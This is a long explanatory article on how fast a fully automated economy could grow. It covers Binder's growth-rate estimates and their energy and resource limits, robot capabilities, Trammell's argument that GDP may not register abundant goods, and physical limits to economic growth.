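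The table gives his yearly growth rates. Each row includes the costs in the row above and adds another. The rates compound continuously, so a rate of 0.61 means output grows by 84 percent in a year. The doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by the rate.

| | Current operating hours | Round the clock, with maintenance stops | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
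| Add the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Add higher mining and energy costs | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Add construction delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects an automated economy to operate somewhere between the last two columns. Its output would double every 9 to 14 months before consumption, or every 1.2 to 2.2 years with consumption. A simpler calculation for 16 rich countries, assuming free labour and current operating hours, gives rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, so the result isn't specific to the United States.

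Robots make little difference to these figures because Binder assumes they are cheap. His robot costs $30,000 and works almost continuously, replacing about four full-time employees. At $30 an hour, that labour would cost about $260,000 a year, so the robot pays for itself in six weeks. For computing, he relies on a rough estimate of the human brain's processing power, which implies that one server with eight AI chips could replace more than 100 workers.

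The plausible range for the computing estimate spans a factor of 10,000. If both robots and computing cost ten times as much, growth at current operating hours falls from 0.56 to 0.33, and the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. In his later article, Binder writes that a tenfold cost increase wouldn't affect growth significantly, which understates his own result. Replying to readers as djbinder, he accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, but he doesn't expect them to stay that high for long.

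### More construction, machinery and metal

An economy growing at the maximum rate would make very different things than today's economy does. The next table gives each industry's share of output at current prices.

| | US economy today | At maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% |
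| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The first six industries grow from about a tenth of output to more than three-fifths. Data centres, which dominate the present AI boom, account for only half a percent. Restaurants and hospitals would contribute almost nothing to this kind of growth, because they don't help build factories.

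In the past, material use rose by roughly 40 to 70 percent when GDP doubled. Binder's model assumes that every industry keeps its present methods, so once the mix of industries has settled, doubling output also doubles the steel, cement and copper used to produce it. GDP could grow at a different rate from physical output, because prices would change enormously.

### Oil, ores and the electricity grid

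Oil would run short first. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover roughly 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that creating today's stock of buildings and equipment took about 500 billion barrels. Doubling that stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion, including the fuel people burn for other purposes in the meantime. Expanding it fivefold would take at least 2,500 billion, far more than remain. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

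Metals are less of a problem. Iron ore is so plentiful that even in an economy ten times as large, mines would need at most 40 percent more equipment per tonne. Copper is scarcer. Miners now work ore averaging about 0.5 percent copper, and in an economy ten times as large they would have to work ore with about 0.15 percent, which needs 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of metal. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, though the wires would need to be thicker. Mining is such a small part of the economy that Binder expects poorer ores to reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first few doublings.

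Replacing fossil fuels slows growth far more. The rates below include the cost of robots and computing, and assume plants run round the clock.

| Energy supply | Yearly growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at present costs | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas extraction needing five times the equipment | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| All nuclear, at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
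| All solar with four-hour batteries, at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Binder's main results don't fully reflect these figures. His row for higher mining and energy costs is meant to cover the switch to a cleaner grid, but it lowers the growth rate only to 0.70, well above the rate for solar or nuclear power. If construction delays and consumption slowed a solar economy by the same proportions as in his main table, it would grow at a rate of about 0.2 and double every 3.4 years instead of every 2.2. Even that estimate may be optimistic, because four hours of storage won't last through a winter night and the calculation leaves out extra transmission lines and backup power.

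Construction delays matter more the faster an economy grows, because materials in a half-built factory could have been producing more materials elsewhere. Part 3 of the series describes this with a one-industry model:

growth rate = rate without delays × e^(−growth rate × delay in years)

With a half-year delay, a growth rate of 0.8 falls to about 0.6. If the growth rate without delays doubled to 1.6, actual growth would rise only to 0.98.

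In Part 1, Binder assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Materials arrive gradually during construction, so a six-month average means a factory takes about a year to build. Most factories now take one to two years, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. If buildings took four years, growth would fall from 0.79 to about 0.48, before accounting for resource depletion.

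### Getting there from today's economy

These growth rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Suppose the steel-and-machines economy starts with 60 machines in steelworks and 40 in machine shops, and machines can't move between the two. It makes only 40 machines in the first year. If it puts all the new machines into the machine shops, it grows by 30, 48 and 65 percent in the first three years before it can reach 70 percent.

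Part 2 makes a similar calculation for the United States with 71 broader industries. It starts when machines can do all the work, and assumes that household consumption stays at today's level and everything else is reinvested. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start from a small base. Utilities, which are mainly electricity, grow more slowly because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. Binder uses their growth as a proxy for the whole economy's growth because all production needs energy.

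| Years until utilities produce | Current operating hours | Round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Four times as much | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Eight times as much | 7.7 | 4.9 |

In the round-the-clock case, construction delays and rising consumption lengthen the first doubling to four or five years. The second takes a little over two more years. By then the economy has mostly shifted to heavy industry and is growing at close to its maximum rate.

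If plants run 24 hours a day, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder notes that prices of physical goods would probably rise at first, as investors outbid other buyers for machinery and builders. Computer prices have already risen for the same reason in the present boom, though on a smaller scale.

### If technology also improves

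Binder's first two articles hold technology fixed. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reach a similar figure for current technology, with robot factories copying themselves about once a year. They treat this as the second of three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers and could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the third, machines that build things at microscopic scale could copy themselves in days or weeks. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the same three stages in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

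The first stage looks optimistic. Moving every office worker into physical work would roughly double the physical workforce, so each worker would also have to produce about five times as much for output to rise tenfold.

Better technology changes the shape of growth as well as its speed. With fixed technology, each doubling takes as long as the last. Suppose instead that the first takes a year and each one after that takes 20 percent less time. All the doublings together, however many there are, would then take no more than five years:

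1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 5

No physical economy could follow this path for long, because shipping, curing concrete and starting up a chip factory all take time. But following it for a few years would be enough to far exceed Binder's estimates.

In Part 3, Binder considers changes that need no inventions: removing offices, driver's cabs and other things that exist only for human workers, replacing durable equipment with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and returning to older production methods. America's von Neumann growth rate, with free labour, has fallen by more than half since 1947 because companies have replaced workers with expensive machinery. If robots made labour cheap, a 1947 steel mill with 50 workers might be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five. With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a rate between 1 and 2, or a doubling every four to eight months,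 before accounting for consumption. He is less sure of these figures because they depend on how far companies could cut back on equipment and on comparisons between goods made 70 years apart.

Part 4 covers more advanced energy technology. Binder estimates that solar power systems designed to last one year instead of 25 could in principle produce enough energy to double their number within weeks. The estimate depends partly on types of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. It is also a limit only for energy, and robots and computer chips have much longer supply chains.

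### What robots can do in 2026

The von Neumann calculation assumes capable robots, and hardware is now cheap enough to make affordable ones plausible. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* reports that companies can now reprogram factory robots for a different job with a small change to their code.

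IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) describes a factory near Mount Fuji where the Japanese company FANUC has used robots to assemble other robots around the clock since 2001. This hasn't led to explosive growth, because assembly is only the last step and the factory still depends on the rest of the economy for metal, motors, chips and electricity. The consultancy Deloitte forecast about 5.5 million installed industrial robots worldwide by 2026 and described the market's growth as relatively modest.

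In Part 5, Binder sorts the tasks of the workers a fast-growing industrial economy would need. More than half would be unnecessary without human staff or could be done remotely. Another 6 percent involve operating vehicles and cranes, and 8 percent inspecting things or reading instruments. The remaining 33 percent need movement and dexterity. Factories account for half of this manual work, outdoor jobs such as construction for 32 percent, and maintenance and repair for 18 percent.

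Robots have recently improved quickly at handling objects. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of manual tasks that he thought were beyond them. Within a few months, the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of the tasks using robots with simple grippers. Holson then published a harder list, which robots had not completed when Binder wrote about it in 2026. No machine can yet install a full set of wiring from start to finish, because loose cables bend unpredictably. A successful demonstration also doesn't prove that a robot can do the job thousands of times without help.

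Rodney Brooks, a leading roboticist, doubts that today's humanoids will learn human dexterity. People rely on about 17,000 touch sensors in each hand, and current robots have nothing comparable. Binder accepts that robot hands are much worse but thinks most production doesn't need good ones. People with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch, manage to farm and weld. A factory can also mount a tool directly on a robot arm instead of giving the robot a hand to hold it.

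The prostheses show that a crude hand can do a lot when a human brain controls it, as do the remotely operated robots that Binder also cites. Both suggest that hardware is a smaller obstacle than software, but neither shows that AI can supply the missing skill. His case for construction is less thorough, because he judges from the general character of the work and hasn't assessed each task.

Repair may be the last job to automate, since every breakdown is different and the broken part may be hard to reach. It accounts for 18 percent of the manual third of the work, or about 6 percent of all tasks. Binder argues that leaving this small a share to people would limit growth eventually, but not immediately. If people had to do one task in 20, workers from all the other jobs could move into it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran out. At 6 percent, output could grow about 17-fold,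 but almost everyone would have to become a repair technician. If only a few people retrained, repair would limit growth much sooner.

### Demand, land, permits and pollution

Binder's figures are ceilings for a given technology, and an economy could stay far below them. Grilo (2026) comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but is very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder also presents his claim as conditional, arguing that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen.

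That goes slightly too far, because owners of automated factories might choose not to expand. In the version of his main table with consumption, the economy reinvests roughly half or more of the output available for growth. Few countries today invest much more than 40 percent of GDP, and the United States invests about a fifth. Still, ordinary saving habits wouldn't keep growth slow. In Part 2, utilities double in under six years, or grow about 12 percent a year, even if people consume 80 percent of output, provided that plants work round the clock and construction causes no delay.

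A shortage of customers could slow growth more. A machine that makes machines is worth building only if somebody eventually wants what those machines produce. Binder points out that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, but at one doubling a year, output would grow tenfold in little more than three years. The people who most need houses and cars would also need money to buy them, and if robots did all the work, people couldn't earn that money as wages.

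Competition between countries could keep factories expanding after consumers had all the goods they wanted. If two countries started at the same size and could both grow at a rate of 0.8 per year, one that reinvested everything would be about twice as large after two years as one that reinvested half. Governments that feared their neighbours might therefore keep building factories, and much of the extra output could be weapons.

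The model includes only buildings and equipment as capital, so land isn't a separate limit. This is reasonable for the first few doublings. American solar farms average very roughly 10 watts per square metre over a year, so generating the country's present electricity from them would take about 0.5 percent of its land. Eight times as much electricity would take 4 percent, but 64 times as much would take about a third, and people would probably object well before that point.

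Permits could slow growth sooner. Waiting for a permit ties up little equipment, so companies could in theory apply early and keep growing. But if output doubles every year and approval takes five years, a company has to apply now for 32 times its present capacity. Few planning authorities would agree to that. Part 3 avoids the problem by assuming that regulatory delays disappear.

Pollution would give governments a good reason to refuse, and clean electricity would remove only some of it. Making cement, for example, releases carbon dioxide from the limestone itself, so three doublings of output with present methods would multiply these emissions by eight. Mining waste and water use would grow similarly unless companies spent more on controlling them, which would leave less to reinvest.

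Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but doubts that it could prevent one, because the profits would be enormous and some state or country would allow it. Because growth would be exponential, even a small exception would matter. In a simplified calculation in Part 2, an automated sector that receives 13 percent of GDP as investment each year doubles total output in about five years, and one that receives 0.1 percent does so in about 12.

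Nuclear power is a partial precedent. Most rich countries have built few reactors since the 1980s, partly because of regulation and public opposition, while China has built dozens. If automated industry followed the same pattern, new factories and power stations would cluster in the places most willing to accept them.

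## Could goods become abundant without GDP showing it?

The economist Philip Trammell argues that goods of every kind could become plentiful while real GDP grew no faster than it does today, even if statisticians measured everything perfectly. Real GDP growth is an average of how fast each product's output grows, weighted by spending, and people spend little on things they have in abundance. So if robots doubled physical output every year or two, GDP would not necessarily double as well.

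### Engel's law and the "Santa Claus hypothesis"

Trammell builds on the conditions mentioned earlier, under which real GDP rises exactly when people are better off. Everyone must have the same tastes, and those tastes must be homothetic, meaning that rich and poor people divide their spending in the same proportions.

Under these conditions, economists can score every combination of goods by how much people like it, and doubling the amount of every good doubles the score. Prices reflect how much one more unit of each good adds to the score, so real consumption grows at the same rate as the score. The score depends only on what people have now, not on how they came to have it.

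In practice, the share of income people spend on different goods changes as their income changes. The German statistician Ernst Engel found in 1857 that poorer families spend a larger share of their income on food. In 1974, Paul Samuelson and Subramanian Swamy warned against assuming that these shares stay fixed, which they called the "Santa Claus hypothesis of homotheticity" (quoted in Hillinger 2002, *A General Theory of Price and Quantity Aggregation and Welfare Measurement*). Economists have mostly kept using the standard indexes anyway, because they are simple and need no information about how tastes change with income.

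So far the error seems to have been modest. *Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences* (Jaravel and Lashkari, 2023) estimates that between 1955 and 2019, prices rose by about 700 percent for the richest American households and 875 percent for the poorest. Accounting for how spending changes with income lowers growth in real consumption from 2.07 to 1.89 percent a year at 2019 prices, but would raise it at 1955 prices. However, consumption per household rose less than fourfold over those 64 years, while some forecasts for AI involve growth by factors of hundreds.

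### Food and string quartets

Suppose an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. Once concerts are well established, their number grows by 1 percent a year.

Trammell assumes that there is a limit to how much satisfaction people can get from any one good, since nobody gains much from a thousandth apple in a day. In the simplest version of his formula:

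satisfaction from a good = quantity ÷ (1 + quantity)

One unit gives half the maximum and nine units give nine-tenths of it. Total satisfaction is the sum for food and quartets.

These tastes aren't homothetic, because scaling up two options equally can change which one people prefer. People would rather have one unit of food, which gives a utility of 0.5, than a tenth of a unit each of food and quartets, which gives 0.18. But if both options become 1,000 times as large, they prefer the mixture, because 100 units of each good give almost 2, while 1,000 units of food give just under 1.

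A good's price depends on how much satisfaction one more unit adds, so food becomes very cheap as it becomes plentiful. In the table, people start with one unit of each good.

| Year | Food | Quartets | Quartets' share of spending | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 11 | 1.6 | 76% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 132 | 2.7 | 96% | 1.1% |
| 200 | 17,300 | 7.3 | 99.9% | 1.0% |

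People have more food and more quartets every year, and growth in food output never slows. But GDP growth falls from 5 percent before quartets are available to about 1 percent, because almost all spending moves to quartets, which remain scarce.

Over the first 100 years in the table, real GDP rises about sevenfold. If nobody had invented quartets, it would have risen 132-fold, and people would have had the same food but no music. The arrival of quartets itself raises GDP about 3.5-fold, if food stays at one unit while quartets go from zero to one. Even including that increase, GDP after a century is only about 26 times its level before quartets.

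Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, use the same example to argue that higher GDP can accompany lower living standards. They think new goods have mattered more to people than larger quantities of old ones. Nathan Rothschild was the richest man in the world when he died of an infection in 1836, and no amount of money could have bought him antibiotics. In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, Trammell imagines an economy that produces only horses. People there might prefer ten horses to five, but even an unlimited number wouldn't make them as well off as a middle-class American today.

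### A new good after full automation

The shift in spending towards quartets is an example of Baumol's cost disease. In debates about AI, economists usually expect the slow-growing good to be something only people can provide. Trammell argues that a new good can have the same effect even if machines make everything.

The 2025 post *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* gives an example. At first the economy makes one good, and output grows by 2 percent a year. Then a technological advance automates all production and makes a second good possible. For 14 years, the economy's capacity to make either good grows by 30 percent a year. People already have enough of the old good, so they spend all their extra income on the new one, until they have 66 units of it for every unit of the old good. GDP grows by 30 percent a year during this period.

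After that, output of the old good doubles every year, while output of the new good stops growing. The old good accounts for one sixty-seventh of spending, so GDP grows by 100 ÷ 67, or 1.5 percent, a year. That is slower than the 2 percent of the years before automation, even though machines do all the work and output of the old good is growing 50 times as fast as it did then.

The result depends on what people want and on the assumption that the new good stops growing, but many new goods, such as computer chips, have grown very fast. Trammell gives two reasons why a wider range of goods might still slow GDP growth. First, if a fixed number of researchers has to improve more products, each product gets less attention. Output per worker might grow by 5 percent a year if all the researchers work on one good, but by only 1 percent a year for each good if they divide their time among five. Second,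 producers learn by making things, and they learn slowly at first because they make only small quantities of an expensive new good.

Neither reason is certain to apply in an automated economy. Robots could greatly increase the number of researchers and could learn to make a new product much faster than people do.

### The same goods but different GDP

When tastes aren't homothetic, real GDP also depends on the order in which the output of different goods grows, which economists call path dependence. Suppose two economies have the same tastes as in the quartet example. Both start with one unit of food and one of quartets and end with 100 of food and two of quartets. Economy A increases its food first, and economy B its quartets.

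| | Economy A | Economy B |
|---|---|---|
| First change | Food from 1 to 100: GDP × 3.3 | Quartets from 1 to 2: GDP × 1.4 |
| Second change | Quartets from 1 to 2: GDP × 1.9 | Food from 1 to 100: GDP × 3.7 |
| Total growth in real GDP | × 6.5 | × 5.2 |

In economy A, the number of quartets doubles after food has become abundant. Quartets then account for about 96 percent of spending, so doubling them almost doubles GDP. In economy B, quartets double before food becomes abundant, when they account for only about half of spending. The two economies end up with the same goods and the same prices, but real GDP has grown about 25 percent more in A.

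The gap can be much larger. Suppose an economy has one unit of food and no quartets, and then adds one unit of quartets. Food output rises a hundredfold, and then people give up quartets. Quartets account for nearly all spending by that point, so losing them cuts GDP by almost 99 percent. The economy ends up with a hundred times as much food as it started with, but only about an eighth of the real GDP.

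Trammell concludes in the Epoch interview that real GDP "is not a quantity". He imagines an alternative American history with the same starting state in 1950 and the same end state in 2025, but in which the iPhone appears in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006. With the right sequence of events in between, real growth over the 75 years could be any number. His interviewer, Anson Ho, replies that physicists have quantities like this too. The work done in moving an object can depend on the route, while its internal energy depends only on its current state. Ho's objection to the wording is fair, but Trammell's practical point holds because people often treat GDP as a description of an economy's current state.

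Returning to fixed prices from an earlier year would remove the path dependence but create a worse problem. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, GDP at the old prices would be enormous, even though little would have changed for most people except the price of orange juice.

Trammell accepts that GDP works well for many comparisons. People generally live better in countries with high GDP than in countries with low GDP, because at any given time people in both could buy the same kinds of goods. GDP also usually falls in bad years and rises over decades of progress. But none of this shows that GDP can rank possible futures in which people invent different things.

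### Every good becomes free, but growth stays the same

Trammell's most extreme model has an endless series of goods. One after another, they get cheaper until each becomes free and unlimited on a set date. He compares this to books. Anyone can open as many free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so readers spend their money on new books.

In the model, a good's price equals the time left until it becomes free, and people can again get only limited satisfaction from any one good. They spend nothing on goods that are already free, or on goods more than one period from becoming free, which are still too expensive. The table shows four of the goods in between.

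| Periods until free (also the price) | Units each person buys | Spending | Growth in units, per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 1,055% |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 289% |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.23 | 434% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.05 | 2,171% |

When a good first becomes affordable, people buy very little of it, so spending on it is low. Spending rises as the price falls, and then drops as people get nearly all they want. Multiplying spending by growth gives the same answer in every row, apart from rounding:

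spending × growth = 1

Every good people are buying therefore contributes equally to GDP growth. Total spending is set at a quarter, so average growth, weighted by spending, is 1 ÷ ¼, or 400 percent per period. The length of a period is arbitrary; if it were 200 years, GDP would grow by 2 percent a year.

Over time, each good moves down the table and new ones enter at the top, so the figures in the table stay the same. GDP growth therefore stays constant, even though output of every good eventually becomes infinite. Trammell notes that slower but still accelerating growth in each good can have a similar effect without output becoming infinite.

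There is some evidence that spending rises and then falls in this way. Trammell cites work by the economist James Bessen, who found this pattern for several important categories of goods. In *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020) explain a similar pattern in whole economies. As countries get richer, agriculture shrinks, services grow, and manufacturing's share rises and then falls. They estimated how demand changes with income and prices from household data for the United States and India and national data for 39 countries.

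Trammell tentatively suggests that this pattern helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady, though he says in the interview that he hasn't measured the size of the effect. The historical evidence supports the idea that spending shifts to other goods as some become abundant, but it doesn't show that output of those other goods will always grow slowly.

### What better surveys could fix

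Trammell's argument differs from the more familiar complaint that GDP undercounts new products. Surveys like those behind GDP-B can estimate the benefit that GDP misses, and researchers can also adjust more carefully for quality. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) describes a study in which two MIT researchers used AI to read almost a century of Sears catalogues. After adjusting for quality improvements, they found that American consumption of goods rose 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, rather than tenfold as existing price indexes imply.

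Corrections like these can make GDP figures more accurate, but they can't remove path dependence. In the quartet example, GDP growth still falls to 1 percent even though statisticians know every price and quantity at every moment.

Even perfect records can miss benefits that arrive late. If air fares fall by 90 percent while a family is too poor to fly, its cost of living doesn't change, because it spends nothing on flights. If the family later gets richer and starts flying, it benefits from the lower fares, but the price index doesn't capture this benefit because fares are no longer falling. *Inequality and Measured Growth* (Oberfield, 2023) uses this effect to show that measured growth can differ between two economies whose living standards improve at the same rate.

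Trammell and Jones propose getting round the problem by measuring how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. If a person's life becomes more worth living, they should be willing to give up more to protect it, whatever goods they consume. Using this method, Trammell and Jones estimate that the value Americans get from their lives has risen more than fivefold since 1940, while conventional calculations suggest it has roughly doubled.

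The estimate depends heavily on the interest rate used in the calculation. If that rate is 4 percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, the value of life has fallen by more than half since 1940. People may also have become more afraid of death for other reasons, such as losing belief in heaven, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*. City Journal calls the method useful but doubts that it will replace GDP soon.

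### If robots can make everything

There is a strong argument that full automation would make GDP growth explode. If robots can make every product, including more robots, industrial output could double every year or two, as in Binder's estimates. If tastes are homothetic, people who can afford twice as much buy twice as much of everything. The robots can make all of it, so GDP doubles as quickly as industrial output. Unlike in Baumol's examples, no task with slow productivity growth holds back the rest of the economy. If the robots also invent better robots, growth speeds up.

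The argument holds even if tastes aren't exactly homothetic, as long as people, companies or governments keep spending a substantial share of their money on something robots can make in ever larger quantities. If a product accounts for 20 percent of spending and its output doubles every year, it alone adds 20 percentage points to annual GDP growth. Weapons could be such a product if countries were competing for power, and so could computing or spacecraft. GDP growth stays low only if spending keeps shifting away from every good whose output grows quickly.

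Trammell adds a second argument for explosive growth. If robots did everything people do but 100 times faster, they could fit the next thousand years of economic history into ten. New products would arrive faster, but so would better ways to make them.

He sees gaps in this argument. Some inventions depend on a long series of steps that must happen one after another, and robots might change which products people invent as well as how quickly. GDP could also grow faster if people shifted their spending, as their incomes rose, towards things that robots could multiply especially quickly.

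In the interview, Trammell says it would be "pretty weird" if GDP kept growing as slowly as today indefinitely, and he calls the possibility a "theoretical curiosity". He considers it more plausible that measured growth could stay fairly low for a while after the world had begun to look very different.

### Trammell's odds

In his 2026 essay, Trammell says he thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply will permanently limit GDP growth before growth reaches ten times its current rate. The limit could be a natural resource, beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths for private jets or contact with other human beings. If robots made everything else nearly free, people might spend most of their money on these.

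Some of these limits exist only because people value the scarce thing. If a government banned renting beaches, people would spend the money on products that robots could make in larger quantities, and GDP growth would rise. But people would be worse off, as they would be if it banned string quartets.

In the other two-thirds of cases, the economy is fully automated, or whatever remains scarce is easy to replace. Trammell's central guess is that growth would then peak at a million to ten million times today's rate. He bases this on octopuses, which can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year. But he is very unsure, and gives a one-in-four chance that growth would peak at less than ten times today's rate even then. This leads to his overall estimate:

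chance of a peak below ten times today's rate = ⅓ + (¼ × ⅔) = ½

His median estimate is therefore that growth will peak at about ten times its current rate. World GDP now grows about 3 percent a year, so the peak would be about 30 percent. At that rate, GDP would become about 700 times as large in 25 years.

These estimates are personal judgements, and Trammell writes that he is better at generating insights than at weighing them. The octopus figure is also weak evidence about GDP, because it describes how fast an animal can multiply in ideal conditions, not how fast an economy can expand its mines and power stations. Despite his argument about new goods, Trammell isn't sceptical about rapid growth, and he considers growth far above 30 percent a year about as likely as growth below it.

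### A 58-fold increase in goods

Goods could become abundant without rapid GDP growth even if nobody invented anything new. Suppose goods make up 30 percent of spending and are a fairly poor substitute for everything else, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Their output then starts growing by 50 percent a year, while everything else grows by 1 percent.

| Years after goods output speeds up | Goods output, compared with the start | Goods' share of spending | Real GDP growth |
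|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 15.7% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 5.6% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 58 | 0.8% | 1.4% |

After ten years, the economy makes 58 times as many goods, but real GDP is only 57 percent higher. The economy would look ordinary to someone who saw only its GDP growth in the tenth year.

In the calculation, GDP growth starts at nearly 16 percent because people still spend a lot on goods when output starts to surge. GDP would probably reflect the boom for longer in a real economy, since the calculation ignores how cheaper vehicles and equipment would help service businesses grow. Many people also have far fewer goods than they want, so world spending on houses and cars could stay high through several doublings of output if poorer people had the money to buy them. A surge in physical goods is therefore more likely to be obscured by modest GDP growth in its later stages than at its beginning.

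GDP can also grow quickly with little growth in physical output. Suppose a new kind of app appears every ten years. Each app accounts for 10 percent of spending for a decade, while its use grows by 50 percent a year. Then its use levels off, it becomes almost free, and another app takes its place. Output of everything else stays the same. The share formula gives GDP growth of 10 percent of 50 percent, or 5 percent a year. After a century, real GDP is about 130 times as large, but the only addition is ten new kinds of app.

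*Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2024) models an economy in which a constant number of new goods appears each period. In this model, real GDP can keep growing at a steady percentage rate without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of what the economy produces.

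## Can value grow without limit on a fixed amount of matter?

If GDP can grow steadily without any quantity growing as fast, an economy of services and virtual goods might seem free of physical limits. The best-known argument against this is simple arithmetic. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times as large as today's (10^70 is a 1 followed by 70 zeros):

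1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it would become about 3 × 10^70 times its current size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and even at the speed of light nobody could reach another large galaxy in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support at least three economies the size of today's world economy. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, the blogger Holden Karnofsky defends this calculation against readers who think creativity can keep raising the quality of life without using more material.

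### Virtual utopias and 69 dice

The economists Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan had the same argument in 2009. Hanson had written that people will eventually learn everything worth knowing about how to arrange atoms, and that the speed of light limits how fast they can reach more atoms. Caplan replied on Econlib that "Economics is about value, not matter." He argued that if people accept vivid virtual goods in place of real ones, everyone could preside over a simulated utopia, and growth of 1 or even 10 percent a year could continue forever inside the simulations. He didn't expect a shortage of computing power to prevent this, because few people would care whether a virtual world was accurate down to the microscopic level.

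Hanson (2009), in *Limits To Growth*, calculated that if the world economy kept doubling every 15 years, it would grow by a factor of 10^200 in 10,000 years. With ten billion people alive today and 10^70 atoms within reach, each atom would then have to support 10^140 people at today's standard of living, or one person 10^140 times as well off.

He then asked what it would mean to be that well off. Take someone living at subsistence level whose satisfaction is the square root of their living standard, a common way to represent dislike of risk. They can either have today's average living standard, about 20 times subsistence, for certain, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and get 10^140 times subsistence only if every die shows a 1.

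- Value of the sure thing: √20 ≈ 4.5
- Value of the gamble: 10^−69 × √(10^140) = 10

This person should roll the dice. Hanson thinks no experience is enjoyable enough for a real person to do so, and concludes that human living standards can't get that high.

Caplan then imagined a universe with one man and a virtual reality machine in which whatever he thinks of happens, and asked why the man's living standard isn't infinitely higher than ours. Hanson replied by asking whether the man would give up half his income for an arbitrarily small chance to use the machine.

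### A year 20 billion times better than perfect

Karnofsky accepts that an economy worth several of today's world economies per atom is conceivable. For example, one person could pay $10^85 for a single experience. World output is a little under $10^14 a year, so that purchase would be worth about 10^71 times annual world output, while a person consists of only about 10^28 atoms.

To show how good such experiences would have to be, Karnofsky supposes, very generously, that the best second of someone's life was worth as much as everything the world produces in a year. A "perfect year" made up entirely of such seconds would be worth about 3 × 10^7 times world output. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having a perfect year, the total would be 3 × 10^77 times world output. Growth of 2 percent a year reaches that figure in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150 years because he counts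 ten times too many seconds in a year.) After another 1,200 years of the same growth, each of those people would need a year 20 billion times better than the perfect one.

Karnofsky writes that his argument "was never meant to be a mathematical proof", but he sees no reason to expect a trend only a couple of centuries old to last another 10,000 years. If people did discover how to arrange matter to produce the most value, he would expect them to do it quickly and then run into the limits.

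### Energy and waste heat

The physicist Tom Murphy starts from energy instead of atoms in *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* (2012). He recounts telling an economist over dinner that US energy use has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1650. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. If the world's energy use grew by even 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold every century, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in about 400 years, whatever the source of the energy.

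Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, find that the planet could become uninhabitable after about 300 years of such growth, when people would be using about 1,000 times as much energy as now, or ten doublings. If robots doubled industrial output every year or two with present methods, as in Binder's estimates, energy use could reach that level in 10 to 20 years. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, but the sunlight reaching Earth is only about 10,000 times present energy use, or 13 doublings. Moving industry into space would lift both limits. Even then, energy use growing by 2 percent a year would within 4,000 to 7,000 years exhaust what the solar system or the galaxy can supply, according to a forum post, *Exponentials vs the Universe*.

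Murphy's economist agreed that energy use must level off, but suggested that people could own virtual mansions instead of real ones. Murphy replied that they would still have to eat, and that the simulation would need a computer. A supercomputer at his university used about 5 megawatts, or 50,000 times as much as a human body. He made the same argument in a 2022 journal article. UC San Diego's *The Outer Limits*, a press release about the article, cites bitcoin mining as a virtual activity that consumes a huge amount of energy.

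Virtual goods need hardware and power, which limits how much computing people can do. It doesn't limit how much they value the result. For example, a computer can show a better film with the same electricity.

### Could energy become almost free?

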